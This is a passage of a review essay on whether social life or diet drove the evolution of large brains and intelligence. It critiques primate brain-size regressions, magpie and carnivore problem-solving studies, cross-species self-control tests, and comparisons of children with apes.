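The pattern matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. With 16 species, coefficients of 0.38 and 0.30 are hard to tell apart, and a non-significant result in one region doesn't show that the regions differ. All three volumes correlate with one another at 0.99, and when Bouret and colleagues added whole-brain volume to the models for the two regions, every other effect disappeared. They also describe the effect of travel distance on whole-brain volume as an order of magnitude larger than that of population density, but the raw coefficients they compare are in different units.

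Population density is also an odd measure of social life, because animals can live in pairs at high density, and a forest with more food can support more animals of any kind. Bouret and colleagues note that higher density brings more competition for food, which may lead animals to travel further.

The table sets the studies side by side. All of them controlled for body size, and all the regressions corrected for ancestry.

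| Study | Primate species | Brain measure | Social measures | Diet and other ecology | Method | What went with larger brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCasien and colleagues | 144 | Whole brain | Group size, social system, mating system | Four types of diet | Generalised least squares | Fruit rather than leaves; no social measure |
| Powell and colleagues | About 100 in each of two data sets | Whole brain | Group size | Leaf-eating, home range, daytime activity, living on the ground | Generalised least squares and Bayesian regression | Home range in both data sets, daytime activity in one |
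| Chambers and colleagues | 83 (52 for neocortex, 49 for cerebellum) | Whole brain, neocortex, cerebellum | Group size, social cohesion | Type and breadth of diet, habitats, home range | Generalised least squares, comparing models | Diet throughout; both social measures for the whole brain |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 | Whole brain | Group size, social system, mating system | Leaf-eating, daytime activity | Model of gradual adaptation | Diets other than leaves, and more complex mating systems |
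| Bouret and colleagues | 16 | Whole brain and two prefrontal regions | Population density | Daily travel distance | Generalised least squares | Longer travel; denser populations, except for the dorsolateral region |

### Why the answers differ

Powell and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the species in Stephan's 1981 collection, which Dunbar had used. The best model then included both group size and leaf-eating in both data sets. In their full samples, group size had appeared in only two of the seven best models. Dunbar's finding therefore holds for the species he used but weakens when other primates are added. Part of the reason may be the lemurs and their relatives, in which Grabowski and colleagues found a negative effect of group size.

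In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested six possible predictors of brain size across 40 species: the number of females in a group, the number of males, age at sexual maturity, life span, how often a species innovates, and the share of fruit in its diet. They ran a model for every combination of predictors, 63 for the whole brain and 63 for the neocortex, and included body weight in all of them. Each predictor appears in 32 of the 63 models for each brain measure.

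| Predictor | Significant for whole brain | Significant for neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 models | 0 of 32 |
| Females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Wartel and colleagues emphasise how unstable the results are, and most of their predictors do gain or lose significance depending on which others are in the model. But two associations are fairly stable. Fruit is associated with whole-brain size and female group size with neocortex size, much as in Shultz and Dunbar's pooled analysis. Wartel and colleagues advise caution about the neocortex result because researchers have tested so many variables on much the same brains that some will look significant by chance. Their caution is reasonable, and because the sample includes Stephan's brains, the result isn't an independent confirmation of Dunbar's.

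Carnivores show a similar split. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) reports no link between sociality and whole-brain size, but a positive one with the relative size of the cerebrum, which includes the neocortex. Results for smaller regions do not always fit the expected pattern. Grabowski and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 43 primates in which hippocampus size was associated with group size as well as range, unlike in Barton and Purvis's analysis.

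Powell and colleagues also matched their two data sets to contain the same species and brain sizes. Diet was then significant in one and home range in the other. Only the field data differed, so this is the clearest evidence that coding alone can change the result. A chimpanzee's group size, for example, could be coded as the size of its whole community or of the party it feeds with on a given day. A species' recorded diet depends on which months researchers observed it, so of two close relatives with similar habits, one may be classified as a leaf eater and the other not. Classifying species by gut anatomy, as Grabowski and colleagues did in their best model, avoids this problem but counts fewer species as leaf eaters.

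Diet, group size and home range vary together, so the estimate for each depends on which others are in the regression. In Wartel and colleagues' models of the whole brain, the p-value for female group size ranges from 0.017 to 0.54. Shultz and Dunbar give a reason to expect this. Their principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measures with a few combined ones, grouped most social and ecological variables into a single component that they call socioecological complexity. If that is right, the data may not be able to show whether the social or the ecological part matters.

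Some of the predictors may also be consequences of a large brain. Big-brained animals take longer to grow up, so adding age at maturity as a control may remove part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure.

DeCasien's result depends on which data are used. When Wartel and colleagues kept her brain data but pooled her figures for diet and group size with figures from other sources, neither diet nor group size was significant. When they instead kept her diet and group size figures but replaced the skull measurements with data from Stephan and a newer set of brain scans, group size was significant and diet was not, the reverse of her finding. They concluded that there was no empirical justification for naming any of the hypotheses they examined as the main cause of primate brain evolution.

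That conclusion is right about the phrase "main cause", but it doesn't make the comparisons uninformative. Leaf eaters tend to have smaller brains in most of the large samples, and group size predicts neocortex size much better than it predicts whole-brain size. Healy and Rowe's *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* had already reviewed more than 50 such analyses and questioned what brain size means, a problem that no choice of model can solve.

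### Whether to correct for ancestry

Dunbar did not correct for shared ancestry in his 2025 preprint on relative neocortex size. He has made three claims that could support that choice: genera usually represent separate evolutionary events, species change grade quickly when they enter new habitats, and primates fall on several lines that don't follow the family tree.

Treating each genus as a separate event only reduces the problem. The claim about quick change is more relevant, since a trait that changes quickly carries little trace of ancestry. But a regression needs correcting only if related species tend to fall on the same side of the regression line, which researchers can measure with a statistic called λ. It is normally between 0 and 1. At 0 the corrected analysis is the same as an ordinary regression, and at 1 it applies the full correction. If Dunbar is right that ancestry doesn't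 matter, the estimated λ will be near 0 and the corrected analysis will give the same answer as his.

For brain size, λ is usually high. It was close to 1 in both of Powell and colleagues' full data sets, and it was 1 in Wartel and colleagues' best models for both the whole brain and the neocortex. But Chambers and colleagues found a λ of 0 in some of their neocortex models, which controlled for the rest of the brain instead of body weight. These results give Dunbar some support for the neocortex and none for the whole brain. However, these models predict brain size, while his regressions predict group size, so he would have to estimate λ for his own.

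The claim that species fall along several lines raises a different problem. If the lines cut across the family tree, they will not show up with or without a correction for ancestry, and a single slope fitted to all the species could mislead.

Grabowski and colleagues make a better argument against the standard correction. Among the lemurs and their relatives, the link between diet and brain size disappears if one assumes a strong influence of ancestry. In their model of gradual adaptation, brain size in this group takes about 4.4 million years to evolve halfway to the optimum for a new diet, and leaf-eating lowers that optimum by 28%. So the standard correction can hide an effect that evolves quickly. The solution is a better model of how traits evolve, not a return to treating species as independent.

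### What Dunbar and Shultz reply

Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, argue that studies setting diet against group size rest on a badly formed question. They rely on the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between what a trait is for and the mechanisms that make it possible. A large brain might be for finding food. Diet might instead be a constraint, if a species can grow a large brain only once it has energy to spare. Or better foraging might be a by-product of a brain that evolved for some other reason. A regression that finds a link with diet does not show which of these is true.

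Dunbar and Shultz are right about this, and DeCasien's two readings of her result illustrate it. But their reply explains only why diet should predict brain size. If group living creates the need for a large brain and diet merely limits it, then among species with similar diets, those in larger groups should still have larger brains. DeCasien, Powell and their colleagues looked for this pattern in whole-brain size and mostly did not find it. Dunbar and Shultz need a further argument for why group size mostly fails to predict brain size once diet is taken into account. The best available argument is that group size is a crude measure and the whole brain is the wrong thing to measure. Powell and colleagues point out, though, that supporters of the hypothesis have themselves used whole-brain size, and have defended this on the grounds that the neocortex makes up most of the brain.

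Dunbar and Shultz also repeat their 2017 argument that social and ecological explanations are compatible. They see the real contrast as between solving an ecological problem alone and solving it as a group. This makes sense, but it means that almost any ecological correlation, including one with home range or predators, is consistent with the social brain hypothesis. To remain testable, the hypothesis has to predict that brain size follows the difficulty of keeping a group together. Nobody yet has a good measure of that difficulty.

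Their third argument is about what limits an animal's success. They start from a standard equation for lifetime reproductive success,

LRS = Σ *l*ₓ*b*ₓ,

where *l*ₓ is the chance of surviving to age *x* and *b*ₓ is the birth rate at that age. They suggest that supporters of ecological explanations implicitly care about birth rates, which depend on food, while supporters of social explanations care about survival, which depends on escaping predators. They cite evidence that in larger animals such as primates, differences in lifespan affect success more than differences in fertility do.

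Even if that evidence is sound, it doesn't favour the social explanation over the dietary one. Animals also die of hunger, and remembering where to find food in a bad season improves survival, so foraging intelligence can act through *l*ₓ just as well as social intelligence can. Supporting the social explanation would require data on what kills primates and whether larger-brained individuals avoid it.

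### Diet supplies the energy, company supplies the need

The most plausible reconciliation is that diet limits how large a brain a species can fuel, while social life makes a larger brain useful. Grabowski and colleagues quote estimates that the human brain takes about 52% of resting energy use in infants and as much as 66% at its peak in childhood. Leaves are a poor way to meet such energy needs, partly because an animal that lives on them needs a large gut, which also uses a lot of energy. Grabowski and colleagues think the ancestors of monkeys and apes probably ate fruit already, so they interpret their diet effect as leaf eaters losing brain tissue, where DeCasien saw fruit eaters gaining it. They concede that finding fruit may instead be what keeps large brains useful, and that lineages that stopped needing this ability may have shifted resources to digestion.

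Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, gives the newest version of the combined account. Primates can protect themselves from predators by having large bodies or by living in large groups. He reports that increases in brain size are associated with living in large groups, and that a species can evolve a significantly larger brain only if it eats more fruit.

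A purely dietary cause predicts much of this too. A fruit diet could lead to larger brains, either because fruit is hard to find or because it supplies energy for abilities of any kind, and larger brains could then make larger groups possible. The two accounts make the same predictions for most kinds of species.

| Diet | Social demands | If diet is the whole cause | If diet pays and social life creates the need |
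|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | High | Large brain | Large brain |
| Rich | Low | Large brain | Small brain |
| Poor | High | Small brain | Small brain |
| Poor | Low | Small brain | Small brain |

Only the second row separates the two explanations, so the informative species are those that eat well and have undemanding social lives. Orangutans, for example, eat a lot of fruit, are relatively solitary and have large brains. They count in favour of diet unless their scattered communities are more demanding than they look. Dunbar treats them as more demanding by counting the resident community as the orangutans' group. A single species can't settle the question. That would take several lineages that moved to a richer diet while staying solitary or in pairs, compared with close relatives that made the same move and also formed larger groups.

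The same table shows why adding diet and group size to a regression as separate terms is a weak test. If diet supplies the energy for the larger brains that social life favours, social life should predict brain size among species with rich diets, but only weakly among those with poor ones. Grabowski and colleagues came close to testing this, because their best model estimates a separate trend for each combination of diet and mating system. Mating system makes a large difference among species that do not specialise in leaves, as the combined account predicts. But the trends for leaf eaters range from about −3.2 to 0.4, with standard errors around 2, so they are too imprecise to show whether mating system matters less when food is poor.

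Separating the effect of energy from that of foraging difficulty would take different measurements. Field workers would need to record each species' daily energy intake and, independently, how hard its food is to predict. Gum and some insects might be rich in energy but easy to find, while some leaves are poor in energy but scattered and seasonal. If brain size follows energy intake, diet is probably a constraint, and something else must explain what large brains are for. If brain size rises with the unpredictability of food among species with similar energy intake, large brains are probably for finding food, and social life would have to explain the remaining variation.

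## Problem-solving tests in magpies, carnivores and primates

If social life made animals intelligent, more social animals should be better at solving problems. Researchers can test this without using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Some compare species, as the brain studies do, and others compare animals of one species that live in groups of different sizes.

### Magpies in large and small groups

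The best-known comparison within a species comes from Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*. They tested 56 wild adult Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds in suburban parkland in Perth. These large songbirds defend a territory with their group, help to feed one another's young, and almost never move to another group. Each bird took four tests alone, with grated mozzarella as the reward.

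| Ability | Task | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | Get cheese out of a transparent tube by going round to an open end, not pecking at the wall | Trials needed to succeed three times in a row, up to 10 |
| Associative learning | Learn whether the dark blue or the light blue lid hides cheese | Trials needed to choose correctly 10 times out of 12 |
| Reversal learning | Learn, a day later, that the other colour now hides it | Same as above |
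| Spatial memory | Find the same baited well among eight, one and two days after training | Wells searched |

Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks. Group size predicted scores better than sex, body mass, foraging efficiency or wariness of the equipment. Birds that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, and a single component accounted for 64.6% of the variation among the 46 birds that completed all four. When Ashton and colleagues repeated the tests two weeks later with equipment that looked different, the birds scored about the same.

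They also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size made no difference at 100 days but had a strong effect at 200 days (15 birds) and 300 days (10 birds). This suggests that growing up in a large group improves learning, and that birds in large groups are not simply cleverer from the start. However, the evidence from 100 days is thin because none of the birds could learn the colours within 20 trials at that age, so they took only two of the four tests.

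Among 22 female magpies, those with better test scores hatched more clutches and raised more young to independence, regardless of group size. Humphrey's ratchet depends on a link like this between cleverness and surviving offspring, which he had not measured. It also requires cleverness to be heritable, but the results from young birds suggest that much of the difference between magpies comes from their upbringing.

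### What a comparison within one species rules out

A comparison between species has to account for every other way in which they differ, such as ancestry, diet, eyesight and what they can do with their hands or beaks. Magpies from different groups share these traits, so an ancient split in the family tree can't produce a correlation among them, as it did with the invented monkeys and lemurs, and a transparent tube is the same physical problem for every bird. Researchers can also use each bird's actual group size instead of a species average, and can test the same bird as it grows up. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, recommend comparing members of one species for similar reasons.

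Genetic differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation too. More than 82% of chicks have a father from outside their mother's group, so genes mix between groups.

Comparing magpies only with other magpies doesn't rule out effects of differences between their territories. Nobody assigned the birds to groups, and the 56 birds provide at most 14 independent observations of group size. An experiment would have to move eggs or chicks between groups, which Ashton, Thornton and Ridley think may be possible in the wild only in species whose members breed at the same time and accept others' young. They list 22 studies of social surroundings within a species, including laboratory experiments, and 19 found a positive effect. But many of the studies measured brains rather than performance, and several compared animals reared in company with animals reared alone. Isolation is stressful for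 social animals and may damage them, so these comparisons do not show that a group of twelve is better for learning than a group of four.

The magpie result is also about how individuals develop, while the social brain hypothesis is about how species evolved. Magpies might learn faster in company even if their ability to learn evolved for finding food. Social and foraging explanations are hard to separate here, because if adults in a group forage in different ways, young birds in large groups see more techniques, which would make the group something like Humphrey's school.

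### Cleverer birds or hungrier ones

*Smarter through group living?* (Smulders, 2018) offers the simpler explanation that birds from large groups may be more motivated to get the cheese. They may face more competition for food, or groups may become large where food is hard to find. A hungrier bird would concentrate better on every task, which would make its four scores correlate. The effect of group size would appear as young birds grow up because adults gradually stop feeding them. Hungrier mothers might also collect more food for their chicks. Ashton and colleagues had found no significant link between a mother's test scores and how much she fed her young, but they had data on only 11 females, and the correlation was fairly large (0.53, p = 0.09).

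Ashton and colleagues had checked body mass, foraging efficiency and how quickly birds approached the equipment, and none of these explained the result. Smulders replies that each is an indirect measure of hunger. A better test would be to offer a bird unlimited food and see how much it eats.

Later work on the same population makes temporary hunger an unlikely explanation. In *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* (Ashton, Thornton and colleagues, 2022), 34 birds retook at least some of the tests after three years, and 27 completed all four both times. Scores on the two learning tasks and the combined score were consistent over that time, but the results for inhibitory control and spatial memory were not statistically significant. The retest can't exclude a lasting difference in motivation, because a bird that is always keen on cheese would also score consistently. The paper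 also reports that one component accounted for 71% of the variation in the second round, but the four loadings it gives for that component imply only 54%.

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, found the group-size effect again in 33 birds whose groups had stayed about the same size for four years, using only the colour-learning task. Their estimate implies that each extra adult in the group reduces the number of trials needed by about 7%. Birds in larger groups did not forage less efficiently, which they take as evidence against stronger competition for food. This weakens Smulders's objection somewhat, though a bird can forage just as efficiently and still be hungrier.

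In the main analysis of 47 birds, fights and chases predicted learning better than group size did. Birds that received more attacks learned faster, at least in the breeding season, but birds involved in aggression with more of their companions learned more slowly. Speechley and colleagues suggest that a bird that is often attacked has more reason to learn which postures and calls come before an attack.

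*Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2025) found the effect of group size at 300 days but not at 200 days, the age at which the 2018 study had found it. Fledglings that received aggression from more companions, or responded to the calls of more companions, also learned faster at 300 days, and these measures again predicted learning better than group size did. But the sample was too small for the analysis to account for which birds belonged to the same group. Birds in one group share a territory as well as a group size, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence, just as treating related species as independent does. The researchers also tested many social measures on 21 birds, so some would probably look important by chance.

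If competing and communicating with companions improves cognition, dealing with neighbours might too. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, watched 89 magpies for a total of 428 hours and counted their encounters with other groups and other species. The number of encounters did not predict scores on any of four food-based tests. In a separate experiment on 17 birds, those that met other groups more often showed a larger difference in alertness between recordings of three intruders and of one. Blackburn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these birds were better at telling the numbers apart. But the recordings of three birds were also longer and louder, and birds used to border disputes may see a larger group as a greater threat.

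In one of the four tests, which was meant to be social, the magpie watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then had to find it. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested whether this skill correlates with the others and found that it does not. The component that the magpies' other scores share may therefore cover less than the term "general intelligence" suggests. The same question arises for apes and children.

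### Carnivores with a puzzle box

Carnivores are a useful test of the social hypothesis because some of them evolved complex societies independently of primates. Spotted hyenas live in large clans with ranked families, much as baboons do. If that kind of life made primates intelligent, it should have had a similar effect on hyenas.

Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested this in 2016 by giving zoo carnivores from 39 species in nine families a closed box with food inside. According to *Big Cat Coalitions*, a study of brain regions in cats, species with larger brains relative to body size were better at opening the box, but sociality made no difference. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that species with larger absolute brain size also tended to do better. A comparison of carnivore brains by Chambers and colleagues also found no support for the social hypothesis.

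Comparisons within a single family seem to support the social brain hypothesis more. In a similar test, lions did better than leopards and tigers, and the researchers attributed this to the lions' social life. *Big Cat Coalitions* suggests that comparisons across nine families can miss such differences. This is possible, since families differ in paws, strength and diet in ways that affect how easily an animal opens a box. But the lion is the only one of these three cats that lives in groups, so any other peculiarity of lions could explain the result equally well.

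The evidence on spotted hyenas is similar. The front part of their cerebrum is larger, relative to the rest, than in less social members of the hyena family. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review comparing dogs' abilities with those of other animals, counts spotted hyenas among the carnivores that seem skilled at physical problems. In a 2020 study by Lily Johnson-Ulrich and Kay Holekamp, group size and social rank predicted how well individual hyenas did on tests of inhibitory control. Group size therefore predicts performance within both magpies and hyenas, but sociality does not predict it across 39 carnivore species. This could be because living in groups helps an individual animal learn but has not made social species cleverer than others, or because the puzzle box is a poor test across species.

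### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues ran the largest comparison in 2014, with 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates and other mammals. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the two tests they used.

- In the *A-not-B task*, an animal learns that food is always in one place. The experimenter then moves the food to another place while the animal watches. Searching in the old place is an error.
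- In the *cylinder task*, an animal first learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent one, and reaching straight for the visible food is an error.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on the self-control tests, and group size was not a strong one. Among primates, species that eat more kinds of food also did better. MacLean and colleagues concluded that self-control evolved along with larger brains and broader diets. This is evidence against the claim that social life produced general intelligence, at least if self-control is a large part of general intelligence and group size is a fair measure of social life.

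The scores are quite noisy. The sample averages about 16 animals per species, and in the A-not-B task each animal passes or fails on a single trial. If half the members of a species can pass, a sample of 16 will typically miss the true figure by about 12 percentage points. This noise makes every correlation look weaker, including any with group size, although the correlation with brain volume was still detectable.

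*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, a 2025 re-analysis of these data, argues that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control. In the A-not-B task, 14 species of monkeys and apes did better than chance, which the re-analysis took to be one in three. No other group did. MacLean and colleagues had also found the link with brain size only in monkeys and apes. If so, the relationship across 36 species holds only within this one branch of the primates.

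However, the comparison with chance is weak for the other animals. It covers only six species of lemurs and their relatives, three birds and one rodent. The reported test for rodents has zero degrees of freedom, so it can't be calculated. Scoring at chance is also an odd sign of poor self-control, because an animal that can't resist going back to the old place should get almost everything wrong. One that scores about a third may not have followed where the food went.

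Birds show that absolute brain volume predicts performance only among fairly close relatives. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes on this kind of test with far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports high scores on the cylinder task for an even smaller songbird. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes the crows' performance to their large number of neurons, which is similar to that of primates with much larger brains. This fits Byrne's suggestion that what matters is the number of components a brain has, for which volume is only a rough substitute.

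### What a test score measures

It is uncertain what scores on the cylinder task measure. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes stopping an unhelpful movement from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, so their poor scores on the cylinder task may reflect a problem with the test. Training with an opaque cylinder adds another problem, because an animal that has learned to go to the end may keep doing so out of habit when the cylinder becomes transparent, without resisting any impulse. Ashton and colleagues therefore left this training out of their magpie tests, but MacLean and colleagues included it, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

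An animal that keeps trying to open a puzzle box will sometimes succeed by luck. *In what sense are dogs special?* reports that researchers who tested meerkats on such puzzles suspected that persistence mattered more than cognitive ability. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, 8 of 35 wild raccoons learned to open a box, and the only good predictor of success was how many different things a raccoon tried on its first visit. Trying many things may be part of intelligence, but it could equally come from boldness or hunger.

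These traits may differ between species for reasons unrelated to intelligence. An animal that digs for its food will probably work at a box for longer than one that grazes, and a species with few predators can be bold at little risk. A social species that is bold because companions keep watch may do well on a test without being any cleverer. Ashton and colleagues could check whether their birds' wariness explained the scores, but there is no obvious way to make a tube equally tempting and strange to all 36 species in a comparison.

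Performance on such tests can still be related to behavior in the wild, though. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compares songbird species on tests in captivity. Species did better if observers had recorded them inventing more new foraging techniques in the wild, and if they had larger brains, in absolute terms or relative to body size. Eating new kinds of food, which takes opportunism more than skill, did not predict success. Persistence could explain part of the link between innovation and test success, since a persistent bird will also find more new techniques in the wild.

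Even a perfect version of these tests could assess only the claim that social life produced general intelligence. Opening a box, remembering which well holds food and reaching round a tube are not social problems, so the results for carnivores and for the 36 species count against that claim, but not against the claim that social life produced a specialised module for social problems. The 2013 lemur study by MacLean, Sandel and colleagues tested both kinds of ability and found that group size predicted social but not nonsocial cognition, as expected if social life produced such a module. In magpies, group size does predict performance on a nonsocial task, learning which lid hides cheese, but this is a difference among individuals of one species, and its cause is probably experience rather than evolution.

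## Children and apes on the same tests: one general ability or separate social skills

The tests on carnivores and primates mostly used non-social problems, so they left open whether social life produced a separate social skill. To find out, researchers have to give the same individuals both social and non-social problems.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from learning to read. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and the orangutans 6. Each participant worked with a human experimenter for three to five hours over several days.

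Ten of the 16 tasks were physical. In one, the experimenter hid a reward and moved it, and the participant had to track its location. In another, the participant had to locate the reward by the noise it made. The six social tasks included following someone's gaze, finding a reward from someone's gestures, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

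| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (4 tasks) | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities (2 tasks) | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality (4 tasks) | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| *All physical tasks* | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning (1 task) | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication (3 tasks) | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (2 tasks) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| *All social tasks* | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well as either ape on the social ones. Human brains are roughly three times the size of apes' brains, and Herrmann and colleagues argue that if the extra tissue had only improved general memory, learning and reasoning, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. They conclude that humans evolved specialised social skills on top of an ape's understanding of the physical world.

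Human adults are also much better than chimpanzees at physical problems, and Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to the social skills. A child who can work out what other people mean and intend can learn their language, then their techniques, and eventually their mathematics. The child doesn't need to start out better than an ape with numbers, because other people have already worked out how to count.

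### Learning from companions

Herrmann and colleagues call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. In their version, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello helped develop, humans have special skills for communicating with others, learning from them and understanding their minds. These skills appear early in childhood and let people take part in a culture.

Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart, of the University of Zurich, defend a broader version that applies to other animals too. Their 2011 paper, *Social learning and evolution*, starts from the idea that learning from others is more efficient than exploring alone. Animals with more chances to learn socially should therefore acquire more skills. Van Schaik and Burkart cite comparisons among wild populations of great apes and experiments on animals raised in isolation or immersed in human culture.

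In Tomasello's version, social life gave humans a separate set of social skills, while in van Schaik's it produced general intelligence. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) explains the reasoning behind van Schaik's version. An animal rarely masters a technique just by watching and has to practise it afterwards by trial and error, so selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone.

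Humphrey saw companions mainly as rivals and partners whose next move an animal has to predict. He described society as like a school, but he thought that learning good techniques there made intelligence less necessary. In the cultural hypothesis, that learning is what rewards intelligence. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* treats both the Machiavellian and the cultural accounts as possible runaway processes. Humphrey's ratchet depends on cleverer rivals, while the cultural process depends on better learners building up more knowledge, which makes learning more worthwhile.

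*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested van Schaik's version on two closely related species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones, and were more cautious and better at restraining their impulses. Van Schaik's version predicts this, but two species provide only one comparison.

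### Were the tests fair to apes?

The apes, unlike the children, had to deal with an adult of another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, whether the partner was a human or another ape made no significant difference. Their apes had grown up in close contact with people, and in a separate test they were bolder than the children with strangers and new objects. Bolder apes did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones, so nervousness probably doesn't explain the low social scores. However, the children had had two and a half years of practice at reading human gestures and glances.

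Captivity might have affected the apes' scores on both the physical and the social tests. Apes that live around people tend to become better with objects, which could have raised the chimpanzees' physical scores to the children's level. Apes raised by their mothers in a wild group might have better social skills than sanctuary apes. But testing wild apes for several hours each would be hard, and Herrmann and colleagues chose sanctuaries with unusually rich surroundings.

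The averages also depend heavily on two tasks. The social average gives its three scales equal weight, although the social learning scale consists of one task with three trials. About two thirds of the children's social lead over chimpanzees comes from that task, and without it the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends on a task in which participants had one chance to fetch a reward with a stick. In that task, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. Children were better at the other three causality tasks, and without the stick task they lead by about 5 points on the physical tasks overall. Their advantage is still much larger on the social tasks, but the contrast is less sharp than the averages suggest.

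Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the causality results. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Social skill would then be part of a broader reasoning ability, though they think this ability probably evolved first for understanding people.

The social tasks may also have been poorly suited to apes. Herrmann and colleagues chose skills that help children take part in a culture, and several tasks required participants to use a helpful person's signals. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* notes that most evidence that apes understand what others see and know comes from contests over food. Experiments in cooperative settings had largely failed to find this understanding. If apes use their social skills mainly on rivals, the tests may have missed what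 apes do best. But few earlier experiments had changed only whether the partner cooperated or competed, and the paper reports that chimpanzees and bonobos adjust how visible their actions are for both kinds of partner.

It is also unclear how much the tests show about large brains. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. The tests may be too easy, too hard or too noisy to detect what apes can do that monkeys can't. If so, they could also miss some differences in physical reasoning between apes and children.

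Dogs provide some independent evidence that social skills are separate from general ability. According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Because people have bred dogs to live with them, this result suggests that selection can improve social skills without improving physical reasoning to match. But these social skills mostly involve responding to humans, so the result doesn't show that dogs are better than chimpanzees at dealing with their own kind.

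### How a general factor works

Psychologists use correlations to measure whether individuals or species that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, which average scores don't show. In people, scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively. A general factor is a single score, calculated from all the tests, that captures as much as possible of what they have in common. In human studies it typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores.

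In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) looked for a general factor across primate species. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging, and added Byrne and Whiten's records of deception. They adjusted the number of reports for how much researchers had published on each species, and extracted the factor from 62 species. The table shows how strongly the five measures correlate across species, and its last two columns show how to calculate a general factor from them.

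| | Foraging | Innovation | Social learning | Deception | Tools | Total | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive foraging | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 3.56 | 0.86 |
| Innovation | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.22 | 0.78 |
| Social learning | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 3.46 | 0.84 |
| Tactical deception | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.58 | 3.17 | 0.77 |
| Tool use | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 | 3.57 | 0.87 |

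1. Add up each row. A measure that correlates strongly with the others has a high total.
2. Add the five totals, which gives 16.98, and take the square root, which is 4.12.
3. Divide each total by 4.12. The result is the measure's loading, which estimates how strongly it correlates with the general factor.
4. Square the loadings and average them. The result is 0.68, so the factor accounts for about 68% of the variation.

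This is a shortcut for the principal component analysis that Reader and colleagues used, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for the most variation. Their loadings are within about 0.03 of these, and their factor accounts for 65% of the variation. Five completely unrelated measures would give 20%, because a factor can always match one of the five.

A strong general factor doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind all the measures. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, so limb measurements would also produce a strong general factor, even though arms and legs are separate. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this kind of objection to Burkart and colleagues, calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *An all-positive correlation matrix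 is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) objects on similar grounds.

Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which abilities start out independent and then help one another to develop. For example, a better memory might make learning easier, and learning might improve memory. Scores would then correlate even without any general ability at the start. To show that a factor reflects general intelligence, researchers need evidence beyond the correlations, such as whether the factor predicts performance on new, difficult problems.

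### Species that do well across the board

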